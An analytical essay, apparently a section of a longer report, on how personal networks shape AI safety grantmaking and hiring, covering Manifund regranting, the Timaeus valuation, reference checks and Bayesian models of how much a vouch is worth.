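When Manifund announced the programme, several commenters worried that its network was too narrow. Regrantors mostly fund people they know, and the first group came largely from the San Francisco Bay Area. Manifund's staff agreed that this was a weakness. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what he funded. His reply would support the critics if he found projects through the same contacts as the other regrantors.

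Since then the network has grown partly by promoting its own members. Three of the first ten regrantors announced for 2025 had worked at organisations that Manifund regrantors had funded. When Manifund (2026) listed 34 people it would like as regrantors, four were in a category for founders and successful grantees. A category for people with unusual networks had one name, a student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety office near Berkeley. Manifund admitted that the list needed more people in that category.

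The open website helps outsiders get seen, but a regrantor still has to choose their proposal, and regrantors are busy and unpaid. Some of the largest grants begin with an invitation. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked the research organisation Forethought to apply and gave it $200,000. Four others added $165,000 in the same month. The $365,000 total made Forethought the largest recipient of the 2025 programme. Its work was already known to at least one of the other four, who said it had been among the biggest influences on his own research.

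Individual budgets don't always produce quick decisions. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over two early applicants. Everyone thought they were obviously good, but each regrantor hoped another would pay.

A mistake by a single regrantor may go unnoticed, because Manifund's checks are mainly legal. One commenter in 2023, who had seen both the LTFF and the Future Fund's programme from the inside, preferred the LTFF's practice of averaging its managers' votes. He thought he made better grants as part of a team. However, regrantors often act together on large grants. Seven of the eight best-funded projects in the 2025 programme had support from at least two regrantors.

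### Conflicts of interest

SFF handles conflicts of interest through recusal, but Manifund lets a grant go ahead once the regrantor has disclosed the conflict in the public explanation. Regrantors may even fund their own projects, although Manifund examines those grants more closely.

Regrantors vary in how much they disclose about their ties to grantees, even from one grant to the next. When Kidd gave $15,000 to Catalyze, which helps people start AI safety organisations, he disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to it, that a founder had been through MATS, and that Catalyze hoped to work from an office he had co-founded. He added that funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve. Shortly before, he had given $20,000 to a team led by Jesse Hoogland, another MATS alumnus. He mentioned the connection but said it was not a conflict of interest, though MATS stood to gain from Hoogland's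 success in the same way.

Manifund drew its sharpest criticism in 2023 for giving a $50,000 regranting budget to Rachel Weinberg, one of its engineers, who had just married Chen. An anonymous commenter asked whether Manifund was handing out privileges to friends. Chen answered that he and Weinberg needed real budgets to test the website, and that he had told the main donor beforehand. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker. She was one of the first regrantors to take an interest in Hoogland's project, which became the one Manifund is proudest of.

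### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

In the summer of 2023, Hoogland and three colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund for six months of work on developmental interpretability. This field studies how the internal structure of neural networks forms during training, particularly during sudden changes called phase transitions. They wrote that they had no other funding but had already applied to SFF and to Lightspeed, another funder.

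Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and had mentored Hoogland at MATS, provided most of the money. Weinberg, Abramovitch and Kidd gave the rest. Richardson (2025), a member of Manifund's staff, writes in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that regranting works best in cases like this, because donors could know from public information that Hubinger was an expert, but only Hubinger knew how good Hoogland was. Richardson gives the four regrantors' total as $143,200. Payments on Hoogland's account page add up to $144,650, and the difference is probably small donations from other people.

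The team became an organisation called Timaeus and received $455,000 from SFF that autumn. Coefficient Giving gave it two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, whose founders came in roughly equal numbers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute. Manifund (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

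Manifund then asks what its regrants would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup and the donors had bought shares in it. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

$32,000,000 / $599,700 ≈ 53.

The $599,700 is evidently SFF's $455,000 plus the $144,650 raised through Manifund. Richardson put SFF's grant at $500,000, which would lower the multiplier from 53 to about 50. If the multiplier is 53, the regrantors' one grant of $143,000 was worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund gives as the whole regranting budget to date.

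Manifund says that it treats each year's donations as a single funding round and assumes that every round sold the same share of the organisation. Its estimate leaves out a consequence of the second assumption, which is that each sale of new shares shrinks the fraction that earlier investors own. After the 2023 donations, Timaeus raised money in 2024 and 2025, and the Resolution grant makes a third later round. If each of these rounds sold a fifth of the organisation, the 2023 donors would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of their original share.

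The table shows what the regrantors' stake would be worth under different assumptions.

| Share of Resolution's grant credited to Timaeus | Manifund's method | With a fifth sold in each later round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8M | $2.0M |
| 20% (Manifund's choice) | $7.6M | $3.9M |
| 50% | $19.1M | $9.8M |

Manifund calls its 20 per cent figure conservative, and half would be defensible given where Resolution's founders came from. But at 20 per cent, and after ordinary dilution, the stake no longer covers the programme's cost.

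Using the estimate to argue for regranting has a more basic problem. It treats all 2023 funding alike, so SFF gets the same 53-fold return as Manifund, which would have turned SFF's $455,000 into about $24 million. The calculation doesn't measure the value of being first, which is the main thing regrantors claim to be good at. If anything, it shows that two funders with quite different ways of choosing grants picked the same winner within a few months of each other.

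The regrants themselves probably only brought the work forward. Hoogland says the money let the team start months earlier than it would have otherwise. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, though this wasn't guaranteed. A few months may be valuable in a field that moves this fast, but they are worth much less than a share of everything Timaeus did afterwards.

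A later grant is also an imperfect measure of success. Investors who buy into a company at a high price expect it to earn more than they paid, but Coefficient Giving's $160 million is money for Resolution to spend, and nobody yet knows what the spending will achieve. It is useful to know that a well-informed funder thinks highly of the team, but this is still one funder's opinion.

Manifund made this estimate while preparing to raise $2 million to $5 million for more regranting. It chose Timaeus from more than 300 grants after seeing how they had turned out. Manifund argues that a few great successes can justify a whole programme, but almost any funder with a few hundred grants can find one that did extremely well.

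### What the grants produced

The research itself is better evidence, though most reports on it come from the people who did it. Hoogland called the first project a major success because the theory's main predictions had held up in several settings. The team wrote papers on two of the systems it had promised to study. When he reported, it had not yet finished classifying the changes it found, which was also part of the plan.

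A second proposal did less well. Hoogland asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. In August 2026 he reported that one of its four planned projects had led to a position paper and a conference paper. Another had contributed to a study that the team never published, although some of its ideas went into a later paper. The team didn't build its planned detector for hidden behaviours, and it never did the fourth project. Timaeus could hardly have done everything with an eighth of the money it had asked for, but a list of successes that stops at the merger omits these results.

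Some of Manifund's other favourite grants have clearer results. Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, in 2023 and now provides interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. A $190,000 regrant paid for WMDP, a set of 3,600 questions about dangerous knowledge. Manifund describes it as the standard test for methods that remove such knowledge from AI models. Adoption by other researchers is stronger evidence of a grant's success than a second grant is.

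A fair test would follow every regrant from 2023, along with the proposals that regrantors read but did not fund. Manifund's public records would make much of this possible. Manifund's own reviews cover only a handful of grants, which it picked because they had gone well or seemed poor fits.

### Regrants that Manifund thought were poor fits

Richardson picked out three regrants, totalling $550,000, that seemed to make poor use of the programme. Chen added that the grants weren't necessarily bad, but other funders could have made them just as well.

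Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for a new test of AI models. The proposal was confidential, so nobody else could judge it or learn from it. Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson wondered why they weren't paying for this project. He also worried that the test might help companies build more capable AI.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a publication his own organisation was starting, which he now edits. Richardson liked the publication. But donors who admire Hendrycks's own work can give to the Center directly, and those who use a regrantor are paying for that person's ability to find good work elsewhere. Hendrycks objected to his grant's place on the list because the publication was only a couple of weeks old. He suggested that Manifund look at WMDP, which he had also funded.

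The third grant was $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a French group that rates how AI companies manage risk. Richardson feared that SaferAI was growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could handle. Gleave stood by the grant, partly because the group could not take money from Coefficient Giving and had few other sources of funding.

Chen noticed that all of these were large grants to established organisations, and that each came from a single, very busy regrantor. He decided not to turn this pattern into a rule, because people are often busy for good reasons and a large bet is sometimes right.

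### When one endorsement leads to another

Manifund has given two versions of how Timaeus was funded. In 2023 it reported that Weinberg offered to add 10 per cent to whatever another regrantor gave, and that Hubinger accepted. In 2026 it wrote that Hubinger funded the project and that Weinberg and Kidd added money because of his funding and endorsement. Hoogland's account shows a payment of $100,000 followed by one of $10,000, which fits either version. Weinberg's interest was a second opinion if she made her offer before she knew Hubinger's, but it mostly repeated his if she was following him.

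Kidd explained his $20,000 grant in enough detail to separate what he knew from what he had heard. He had seen Hoogland respond well to criticism at MATS, had recently met and been impressed by Daniel Murfet, the mathematician behind the research plan, and knew that the team needed money within a week to hire another researcher. This was all new information, but he also cited Hubinger's endorsement and regrant, and admitted that he still didn't fully understand the research after reading about it and watching several talks. His support therefore added little to Hubinger's on whether the idea was sound. Both men had also come to know Hoogland through MATS, so a misleading impression there could have affected both of them.

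Hoogland was "pretty sure" that this public backing helped Timaeus win its later grant from SFF. This process is good for a promising unknown team, but it could help a bad project just as much. An SFF Recommender who counted Hubinger and Kidd as two independent judges of the research would have been too confident. The later section on theory shows by how much.

Other regrantors also rely on people they trust. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had "extremely heavily influenced" his view of it. No other regrantor contributed. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a project on how AI systems might deal with agents they can't communicate with, after asking several people he trusted and hearing only praise. A regrantor explained on Manifund that they funded an independent researcher partly because "someone I trust" had recommended him. A later funder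 can learn very little from this, because the unnamed person might be someone the funder has already asked.

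## References and introductions in alignment hiring

Employers in alignment take a bigger risk on each person than regrantors do. A regrantor who misjudges a researcher loses a few months' funding, while a small research group that makes the same mistake must supervise, pay and perhaps dismiss the person it hired. Most groups therefore ask around but also use interviews and sample tasks. Personal knowledge still affects hiring when the employer decides whom to approach and interview, and again near the end, when it checks references.

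### Finding people who have not applied

SaferAI, the French risk-rating group, published *Building a High Talent Density Organization*, a note that a staff member had written for the team. The author was unhappy with the usual method of posting an advert and picking the best applicant, because the best people for a role probably wouldn't apply, and thought SaferAI should look for them.

The note tells staff to go through their own contacts and to ask training programmes and career advisers, including MATS and 80,000 Hours, for shortlists. They should ask well-connected people for referrals on a call, because few people stop to think of names when they answer an email. It also helps to ask about a particular skill. The note suggests asking which of the risk modellers someone has worked with is best at spotting the strategic questions, because "Who is the best risk modeller you know?" is too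 vague. SaferAI then looks for a warm introduction, or asks a colleague who has met the person to write first. If the person isn't interested, SaferAI asks them for more names. The author doubted that this last step would work, but many people who didn't want a new job have since spent time on calls suggesting others.

This kind of search reaches people who never read job adverts, but whom it finds depends on whom the staff already know. Shortlists from training programmes widen the search, since programmes like MATS take applications from strangers. The note also passes on advice that an employer may need to meet a strong prospect three or four times before the formal process begins. By then the prospect knows far more about the job than someone who has only read the advert.

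An invitation can determine whether a person applies. Ridsdale, who manages recruiting at the Centre for Effective Altruism, applied for that job only after a direct invitation and would very likely have overlooked it otherwise.

### Choosing whom to interview

Open hiring rounds take a lot of staff time. Rowe (2025), in *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, draws on several dozen rounds for about 15 organisations, many of them linked to effective altruism. He typically spends 50 to 60 hours on hiring one person to manage directly, and expects colleagues to spend about the same in total. He reports that organisations in this community rely heavily on referrals and on signs that a candidate knows the field and shares its values. For example, a recruiter who knows the field would see that someone who worked on safety policy at Anthropic probably has a different outlook from someone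 who worked at Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Rowe is not convinced that such clues deserve much weight.

In one online debate, a frustrated applicant argued that charities waste money on open hiring rounds when good candidates are already well known. A recruiter for animal charities replied that a bad hire costs three to five times as much as a hiring round. On those figures, hiring through contacts saves money unless it raises the chance of a bad hire by at least 20 to 33 percentage points. But this calculation leaves out the better candidate an open round might have found, and in research, missing that person could be a larger loss than making a bad hire.

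Marius Hobbhahn gives the best-known account of the opposite view, that connections matter little. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he describes applying for several alignment jobs in 2022. He reached the final stages more than once but got no offers. At first he suspected that the people chosen over him were just well connected. The field is small enough that he often knew them, and once he learned who had been chosen, he agreed each time that they suited the job better.

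Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and conducted 70 to 100 interviews in 2023. He found that candidates could rarely fake expertise for an hour. In his view a network "helps a bit", but evidence of similar work helps much more. He compares two candidates with the same education and equally interesting ideas, one of whom has also finished a three-month interpretability project and published the code. The employer can judge that candidate's skill, persistence and interest without asking anyone. Public work can also replace an introduction. When people approached Hobbhahn about jobs or projects, they almost always mentioned one of his blog posts.

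His account is more credible because he was the one who lost. But he was comparing finalists, so we can infer little from his account about people who were rejected earlier or never heard of the vacancy. Neel Nanda, who selects researchers for MATS, replied that screening CVs is very noisy and favours people with recognisable credentials. He learns far more from a ten-hour task and accepts many applicants who look mediocre on paper.

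Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists (people for operations and management), commented on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) that candidates should demonstrate success at the job they want, which he said can be particularly hard for generalists. A researcher can publish code, but hardly anyone outside an organisation can see how well somebody ran its payroll or rescued a failing project. A generalist without a known referee therefore needs a good work test more than a researcher does.

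### References before an offer

Employers traditionally leave references until last. Kaplan-Moss's *How to Check References* recommends checking them after the employer has decided to make an offer, while the two sides negotiate pay. At that stage a reference can stop a hire but can do little to help a weaker-looking candidate overtake the favourite. Bridgespan's *The Reference Check*, a guide for nonprofits, suggests sometimes calling the referees of several finalists, because what they say may change who comes first.

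Anthropic starts checking references earlier. In the advert for its 2025 AI safety fellowship, which gave new researchers a mentor and a project for at least two months, Anthropic asked applicants to name referees on the application form. It collected written comments from referees while applicants took a 90-minute coding test, and phoned referees during the final interviews. By default it didn't warn applicants before contacting referees, but applicants could ask for notice and give a reason. In a later advert, Anthropic listed the reference check alongside the initial application.

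Checking references early gives the employer more information for deciding whom to test further, but it uses up referees' goodwill. A commenter on *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, a discussion of recruitment at the Effective Altruism Foundation, hesitated to ask academic referees too often. If employers contacted referees early, the commenter would apply for fewer jobs and might skip those they were unlikely to get. Applicants with a dozen willing referees would hardly have this problem.

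In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that the strongest signal for employers is having worked with a candidate themselves, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. This counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers are short of senior people to supervise juniors, so they feel they can't risk a mistake. They put little weight on ordinary academic letters because, in the words of one complaint, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

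MATS calls these findings impressions from interviews, not measurements. It also has an interest in them, since it runs a programme in which known researchers observe newcomers for months. Still, Anthropic evidently values that kind of observation too. It reports that over 35 per cent of its past fellows later joined it full-time. By then Anthropic had seen them work and no longer needed a referee to assess them, but they had to pass the earlier reference check to become fellows.

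### What a careful caller asks

Suppose a small interpretability group has a finalist who says she led a project at university. Someone from the group sends her former supervisor a few questions and then phones. The caller asks when the supervisor worked with her and how closely he saw her work. The caller also asks who chose the research question, what she did when the first results made no sense, and how many hours of supervision she needed each week. Finally, the caller asks how she compares with other students he has supervised at that stage, and how many there have been.

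These questions make it harder for a referee to answer with only general praise. The Government of Canada's *Tips for the Reference Checker* likewise tells callers to send the form ahead and ask for facts and incidents instead of opinions. The question about numbers makes the answer easier to interpret, since "the best student I've had" means more from someone who has taught fifty students than from someone who has taught two.

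Holloway's *Designing Reference Questions* explains why some popular questions fail. A stranger's rating of the candidate out of ten is hard to interpret because "one person's 7 is another person's 9". Asking whether the candidate knows Python is too vague, and a test would tell the employer more accurately. Telling the referee that she seemed strong at Python and asking if they agree makes it hard for them to say anything else. Most people also won't describe a colleague's greatest weakness to a stranger. Grove Ventures' *Reference check*, an investor's guide, instead suggests asking how the caller could support the candidate in the new job. A referee who would never call her disorganised may still recommend giving her a firm project manager.

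Referees also speak more freely if they expect the employer to keep their comments private. The Canadian guide requires callers to warn referees that the applicant can ask to see what they said. This protects applicants from false accusations but probably discourages some true ones.

A small field could make referees more honest or less. One hiring manager with over ten years' experience in effective altruism thinks people in a small professional pool tell the truth because they will have to work with the caller again. Grove Ventures, however, has found that referees in Israel often give positive feedback because the ecosystem is small and they don't want to damage anyone's prospects. Both could be true in alignment, where a referee may expect to meet both the caller and the candidate again. Which relationship matters more will vary from case to case.

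### Asking people the candidate did not name

The same hiring manager likes to find referees who have worked with both the candidate and the person hiring. The person hiring then knows what the referee considers good work and how freely they give praise. The manager also opposes a blanket ban on referees with a conflict of interest, because the people who know a candidate best often like them or stand to gain from their success. The manager thinks employers should listen to these referees and discount what they say accordingly.

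If such referees are not on the candidate's list, the employer takes a back-channel reference. This is useful when the candidate has named only admirers, but it can also reveal the candidate's job search to their current employer, or raise an old quarrel that the candidate never gets to explain. Another experienced recruiter in the community has noticed more of these requests and worries that they bias decisions. The recruiter now declines most of them and usually asks the hiring manager to get the candidate's consent first.

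Relying heavily on references also gives referees power over the people who need a reference. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who thought references very useful for hiring pointed out that candidates then have a reason to please potential referees. They might do it by working well with others, but they might also flatter a referee or keep quiet about being harassed by one.

### Four advantages of knowing people

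Insiders have at least four advantages in hiring, which have different causes and call for different remedies. Arguments about insiders often treat any advantage as favouritism.

Insiders hear about openings because friends forward them adverts and employers like SaferAI seek them out. A group with a fair selection process could still hire mainly insiders if few others knew it was hiring. Posting jobs more widely would help, though it would also mean more applications to read.

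Insiders are also more likely to know which research problems an organisation takes seriously and which words to use for them. A field-builder who had spoken to dozens of experienced professionals at conferences argued that many get rejected early because they lack this "context". His long reading list for newcomers covered concepts, books, well-known thinkers and the history of the movement, including the FTX collapse.

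A hiring manager at a small AI governance group disagreed with part of this. Candidates there don't need to know the community's people, events or jargon, but they do need to care about having an impact, have thought seriously about the risks of AI, and accept that advanced AI may arrive soon. The manager had deliberately looked for candidates outside the field, which they thought had hired too much from within.

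The distinction is sensible, but outsiders still face some of the same difficulty. An interviewer may mistake unfamiliar wording for disagreement, and a candidate who knows the expected answers can give them without believing them. Some jobs also require knowledge that takes a long time to pick up. An Open Philanthropy employee, commenting in a personal capacity, noted that a financier moving into grantmaking might have to learn the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies and get a sense of the wider funding landscape. Employers can help by stating in the advert which beliefs and knowledge the job requires.

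Insiders also have referees whose praise evaluators know how to interpret. If the person hiring knows that a referee rarely praises anyone, one warm sentence from that referee may count for more than a glowing letter from a stranger. An excellent student at a university with no alignment researchers may have only the glowing letter. She has less usable evidence to offer, even though nobody has treated her unfairly. Employers who spoke to MATS wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of research taste, speed, communication and independence. These would make references easier to compare, but only for people who already had a place with a mentor.

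Finally, an evaluator may prefer someone because of the tie itself, as when a manager picks a friend over a better candidate or feels obliged to a colleague who recommended someone. Of the four advantages, only this one is favouritism, though all four exclude people. It is also the hardest to prove from outside, because a manager who hires a friend can usually say truthfully that they know the friend's work.

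Employers sometimes prefer connected candidates because the job requires connections, not because they favor friends. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a research lead as someone who can, among other things, use a strong professional network to get things done. But an employer who asks for this will naturally hire more insiders.

Some critics suspect that people in the field favor candidates who resemble them, not just those they know. One commenter on the field-builder's post said he had often encountered bias against older people in effective altruism, and thought left-leaning politics helped candidates fit in. Another, who had just turned 50, had not encountered this bias and found people receptive. These two accounts don't show which experience is more common.

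### How funders' forms ask for references

*EA is too reliant on personal connections* argues that organisations should be able to succeed without assuming personal trust. In the discussion, one reader described a programme whose application form asked for a reference, preferably from someone the organiser knew. The reader had been rejected twice and did not know whether the reference was the reason.

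Another commenter considered the EA Funds application form a good compromise. It told applicants that references from people in effective altruism and nearby communities were particularly useful, especially from people whose work and thinking the fund's managers were likely to know, but it didn't require one. The commenter thought this openly acknowledged that being in the managers' network helped, while still letting strangers apply.

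The first reader saw little difference between requesting a known referee and requiring one, because evaluators who prefer a known referee will tend to choose people who have one. That is probably true when many applicants are near the cutoff. But a stranger whose proposal is good enough on its own can still succeed if the referee is optional. A funder would have to publish success rates for applicants with and without known referees to show how much the wording matters.

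The essay's critics also argued that shared values matter in hiring and that the community should not give up the benefits of personal trust before it has to. The author agreed about values but thought that being a friend of a friend was poor evidence of them, and that employers would make fewer bad hires if they asked candidates to show that they cared about the mission.

### How many jobs go to insiders

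First-hand accounts show that employers do all these things, and how applicants and managers feel about them. But the accounts weren't selected to be representative, so they can't show how often employers do these things or whether the people hired this way are better. A disappointed applicant, for example, has more reason to write a post than someone who got the job through a friend.

The recent surveys don't fill this gap. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports on 38 people who run organisations working to make advanced AI go well. It covers who they want to hire, how candidates can improve and which qualities are hardest to find, but not how the leaders found their existing staff.

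*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* was written by two people trying to move into operations work in AI safety. They contacted about 20 organisations and based their first findings on seven interviews, one of them a follow-up with someone already interviewed, and one written reply. Four participants said outright that they mostly filled generalist roles through personal connections, and all but one of the rest implied it. Practical work tests were still the main signal for operations jobs, so a connection often got a candidate considered but did not decide the outcome. The sample is tiny and leans towards governance and fieldbuilding groups, and the interviewers acknowledged that their own job searches might have biased them. A commenter on the write-up called the preference for people within the field "typical tribalism".

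Not all the participants defended the practice. Most wanted more outsiders in operations and programme roles, and several thought an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. One organisation had hired a senior person with no background in the field, who learned enough in that time and made a large difference. Participants disagreed about research managers, who some thought needed to know the research well from the start.

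The field-builder who wrote about context thought 30 to 50 per cent of paid roles across the field might bypass ordinary open rounds, including cases where volunteers became staff or people raised money for their own projects. A commenter guessed more than 80 per cent for senior hires and about 20 per cent for junior ones. These guesses are compatible if senior people make up between a sixth and a half of all hires, but neither is based on a count.

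Counting adverts doesn't help much, because it misses unadvertised jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title, and only 6 per cent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. If senior jobs are the most likely to go unadvertised, they make up an even larger share of all vacancies.

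Rowe has rarely seen an employer check whether its assessments predicted job performance, or look at what became of the candidates it rejected. One commenter on hiring practice suggested letting a few randomly chosen rejected applicants through to the next stage, to see how many did well there. A staff member at an animal charity told Rowe that her organisation would like to track rejected candidates but didn't have time, and was too small to learn much from experiments. Noticing which rejected candidates later do good work elsewhere in the field takes less time, but misses those who gave up and left the field.

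## When a recommendation carries information: the theory

Employers and funders in alignment rarely check how their referees' predictions turned out, so it helps to work out what a referee must be like for a vouch to be useful. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a funder, and 100 of them would do strong work. A referee who knows them all endorses 80 per cent of the strong applicants and 20 per cent of the weak ones. He therefore endorses 80 strong applicants and 180 weak ones, so his endorsement raises the probability that an applicant is strong from 10 per cent to 31 per cent (80 in 260).

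Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(strong, given a vouch) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

The referee is a fairly good judge, but most of the people he endorses are weak because weak applicants outnumbered strong ones nine to one.

### What makes a vouch strong

The arithmetic is easier with odds. The applicant starts at 1 to 9. A vouch multiplies those odds by the referee's endorsement rate for strong candidates divided by his rate for weak ones. Here that is 80/20, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 9. If he endorsed half the weak candidates, the ratio would drop to 1.6 and the vouch would raise the chance only to 15 per cent. If he endorsed everyone, the funder would learn nothing from the vouch, even if it was sincere.

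Strictness can therefore matter more than skill at spotting talent. Suppose a strict referee endorses only 40 per cent of strong candidates, but also only 2 per cent of weak ones. Her ratio is 20, so her vouch raises the chance that a candidate is strong to 69 per cent. The funder learns little when she declines to endorse someone, since that candidate still has a 6 per cent chance of being strong, compared with under 3 per cent for the first referee.

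The value of a vouch also depends on when the evaluator asks for it. If interviews and work tests have already brought a finalist to an even chance, the first referee's endorsement takes her to 80 per cent and his refusal takes her down to 20. At that stage a refusal can easily change the decision, whereas among raw applicants it only confirms what was already likely. (This assumes that he judges finalists as well as he judges everyone else. He may not, because weak candidates who get through interviews tend to be impressive in person and may have impressed him too.)

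### Two vouches or one

If a second referee of the same quality has formed her own opinion, her vouch multiplies the odds by 4 again, from 4:9 to 16:9, and the chance rises to 64 per cent. If she is only repeating what the first referee told her, the chance stays at 31 per cent.

Most real cases fall somewhere between. Suppose the second referee copies the first half the time and otherwise judges for herself. Among candidates the first has endorsed, the second will endorse 90 per cent of the strong ones and 60 per cent of the weak ones. Her vouch then multiplies the odds that a candidate is strong by only 1.5, raising the chance to 40 per cent.

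Kidd's regrant to Timaeus, which relied on Hubinger's opinion of the research, was a case of this kind. On the figures in this example, a funder who counted Kidd and Hubinger as independent judges of the research would have put its chance at 64 per cent when the evidence supported 31 to 40 per cent. Kidd's opinion of Hoogland's character, though, was largely his own. Two people's vouches can be independent on one question and nearly repeat each other on another, so a funder needs to ask what each person saw at first hand.

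### Chains

Often the funder doesn't know the referee either, and has to ask a colleague whether the referee is reliable. Suppose this leaves an 80 per cent chance that the referee is reliable, and that an unreliable referee endorses half of all candidates, strong or weak. Strong candidates then get an endorsement 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) and weak ones 26 per cent of the time. The vouch now raises the chance that a candidate is strong to 24 per cent instead of 31.

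If the colleague is also relying on someone else's word, and that link is equally uncertain, the chance that both links hold is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. The vouch is then worth 20 per cent, or 17 per cent with a third such link. Each link looks safe to the person relying on it, but after a few links the funder knows little more than before anyone vouched.

These figures describe a favourable case for the chain, in which the unreliable referee is only careless. If he were a fraud who endorsed every weak candidate and no strong ones, a single uncertain link would lower the chance to 16 per cent. FTX is discussed as a chain of this sort in the later section on failures.

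### Why referees inflate

So far the referee has had no stake in the outcome, but in practice he may like the candidate or want his students to do well. *Reputation, Competition, and Lies in Labor Market Recommendations* (Câmara, Jia and Raffiee, 2022) models a referee who knows whether his candidate is strong and gains if she gets the job. The employer knows that referees tend to be biased but can't tell how biased this one is. The referee always recommends a strong candidate, since he has nothing to lose. With a weak one, he must weigh his gain against the damage to his reputation if the employer hires her and finds out she is weak.

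If praise costs him nothing, he recommends everyone and the employer learns to ignore him. The reputational cost is what makes his word worth something. Suppose a weak candidate has a 20 per cent chance of the job without his recommendation and a 50 per cent chance with it, and that getting her hired is worth 10 to him. Recommending her gains him 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. But half the time the employer will hire her and be disappointed. A referee who would then lose 4 units of reputation expects to lose 2, so he lies. One who would lose 8 expects to lose 4, so he stays silent. In general the referee lies when

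*b* × (*h*₁ − *h*₀) / *h*₁ > *L*,

where *b* is what the hire is worth to him, *h*₁ and *h*₀ are the candidate's chances with and without the recommendation, and *L* is the reputation he would lose.

Câmara and colleagues assume that *L* is larger for people with better reputations, because a good reputation takes a long time to build and is easily lost. Respected referees therefore lie less. Under some further conditions, their reputations tend to keep rising, while referees with poor reputations have little to lose, so they lie more and their reputations fall further. An employer with many excellent alternatives gets more honest recommendations, because an exaggerated reference does little to help a weak candidate compete with them. If this holds in alignment, a famous laboratory would get more honest recommendations than a new group that badly needs them.

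In this model, reputation represents future dealings. A mentor who sends candidates to the same employers every year has a lot to protect, while a professor who will write to an alignment group only once has almost nothing. The employer must also be able to discover the mistake. If it found out only half the time, the referee with 8 to lose would expect to lose 2 instead of 4, and he would lie as well. An employer usually learns within months whether a new colleague can do the job, but a funder may wait years for results, so the same referee has more reason to exaggerate to a funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's scoring of its Speculators is one way to shorten that wait.

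Real people are somewhat more honest than this referee. Câmara and colleagues report that when Chung and Harbaugh (2019) ran a similar game in the laboratory, most advisers were somewhat reluctant to lie, and the people they advised only partly discounted biased advice.

*Employee referrals as a screening device* (Ekinci, 2016) models a different incentive. In the model, able people tend to know able people, so an employee who refers a strong candidate also makes himself look good. This would explain how a firm can get good referrals while paying a flat fee regardless of how the new hire performs. Câmara and colleagues point out that in a model like this, the incentive may fade once the employer has learned how able the employee is. A newcomer whose ability is still unknown would then refer more carefully than an established star, whereas in their own model the star has the most to lose.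 One person could easily have both motives.

### Competing referees

Saloner's *Old Boy Networks as Screening Mechanisms* (1985) asked whether competition between referees could keep them truthful. In his model, as Câmara and colleagues describe it, two referees compete, and the employer chooses as well as if it knew everything the referees know.

A reference can carry information without being literally accurate. If two supervisors describe good students as excellent and excellent ones as outstanding, an employer who knows their habits can still pick the right person. But once good and excellent students both get the highest praise available, the employer can't tell them apart, however much they discount the praise. The academic letters that employers complained about to MATS come from a market that has reached this point.

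Employers who write references for each other have another reason to hold back: an honest reference gives useful information to a competitor. *How to achieve cooperation in employer referral networks* treats this as a cooperation problem, since all employers would gain if references were honest and they could avoid people who had performed badly elsewhere. Alignment groups compete for staff and often for the same grants, so they face some of the same temptation even when they share a mission.

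### What happens to people without connections

Even honest referrals change the prospects of everyone who doesn't get one. Montgomery (1991) built the standard model of this effect in *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes*. In the model, able workers are more likely to know other able workers. A firm that already employs an able worker therefore has good reason to hire through that worker's referrals, and the remaining candidates go to the open market.

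*Information channels in labor markets* (Casella and Hanaki, 2008) uses a simplified version in which the effect is easy to calculate. Half of all young workers are productive. Each knows one older worker, who has, say, an 80 per cent chance of being the same type. Within each type, chance decides who knows whom, so about 63 per cent of older workers know at least one young person they could refer. If only the firms with productive employees ask for referrals, 80 per cent of the people they hire this way will be productive. Among the young workers left on the open market, the productive share falls from 50 to 36 per cent, so firms there will pay less. A productive worker whose contact happens to be unproductive is therefore paid less, although nobody has misjudged her.

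In Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020), *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, people without connections do worse than people with them, even though both groups start out equally able. The unconnected miss the early chance that a referral brings, and are then in the same pool as people whom an employer has already considered and rejected.

Suppose that the referee knows only 500 of the funder's 1,000 applicants, that 50 of those 500 are strong, and that the funder backs everyone he endorses. He endorses 40 strong people and 90 weak ones. That leaves 870 people, 60 of them strong, so a randomly chosen one has a 7 per cent chance of being strong. But the chance is still 10 per cent for the 500 he doesn't know, and under 3 per cent for the 370 he knows but didn't endorse. A funder who can't tell the two groups apart will underrate the applicants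 the referee doesn't know.

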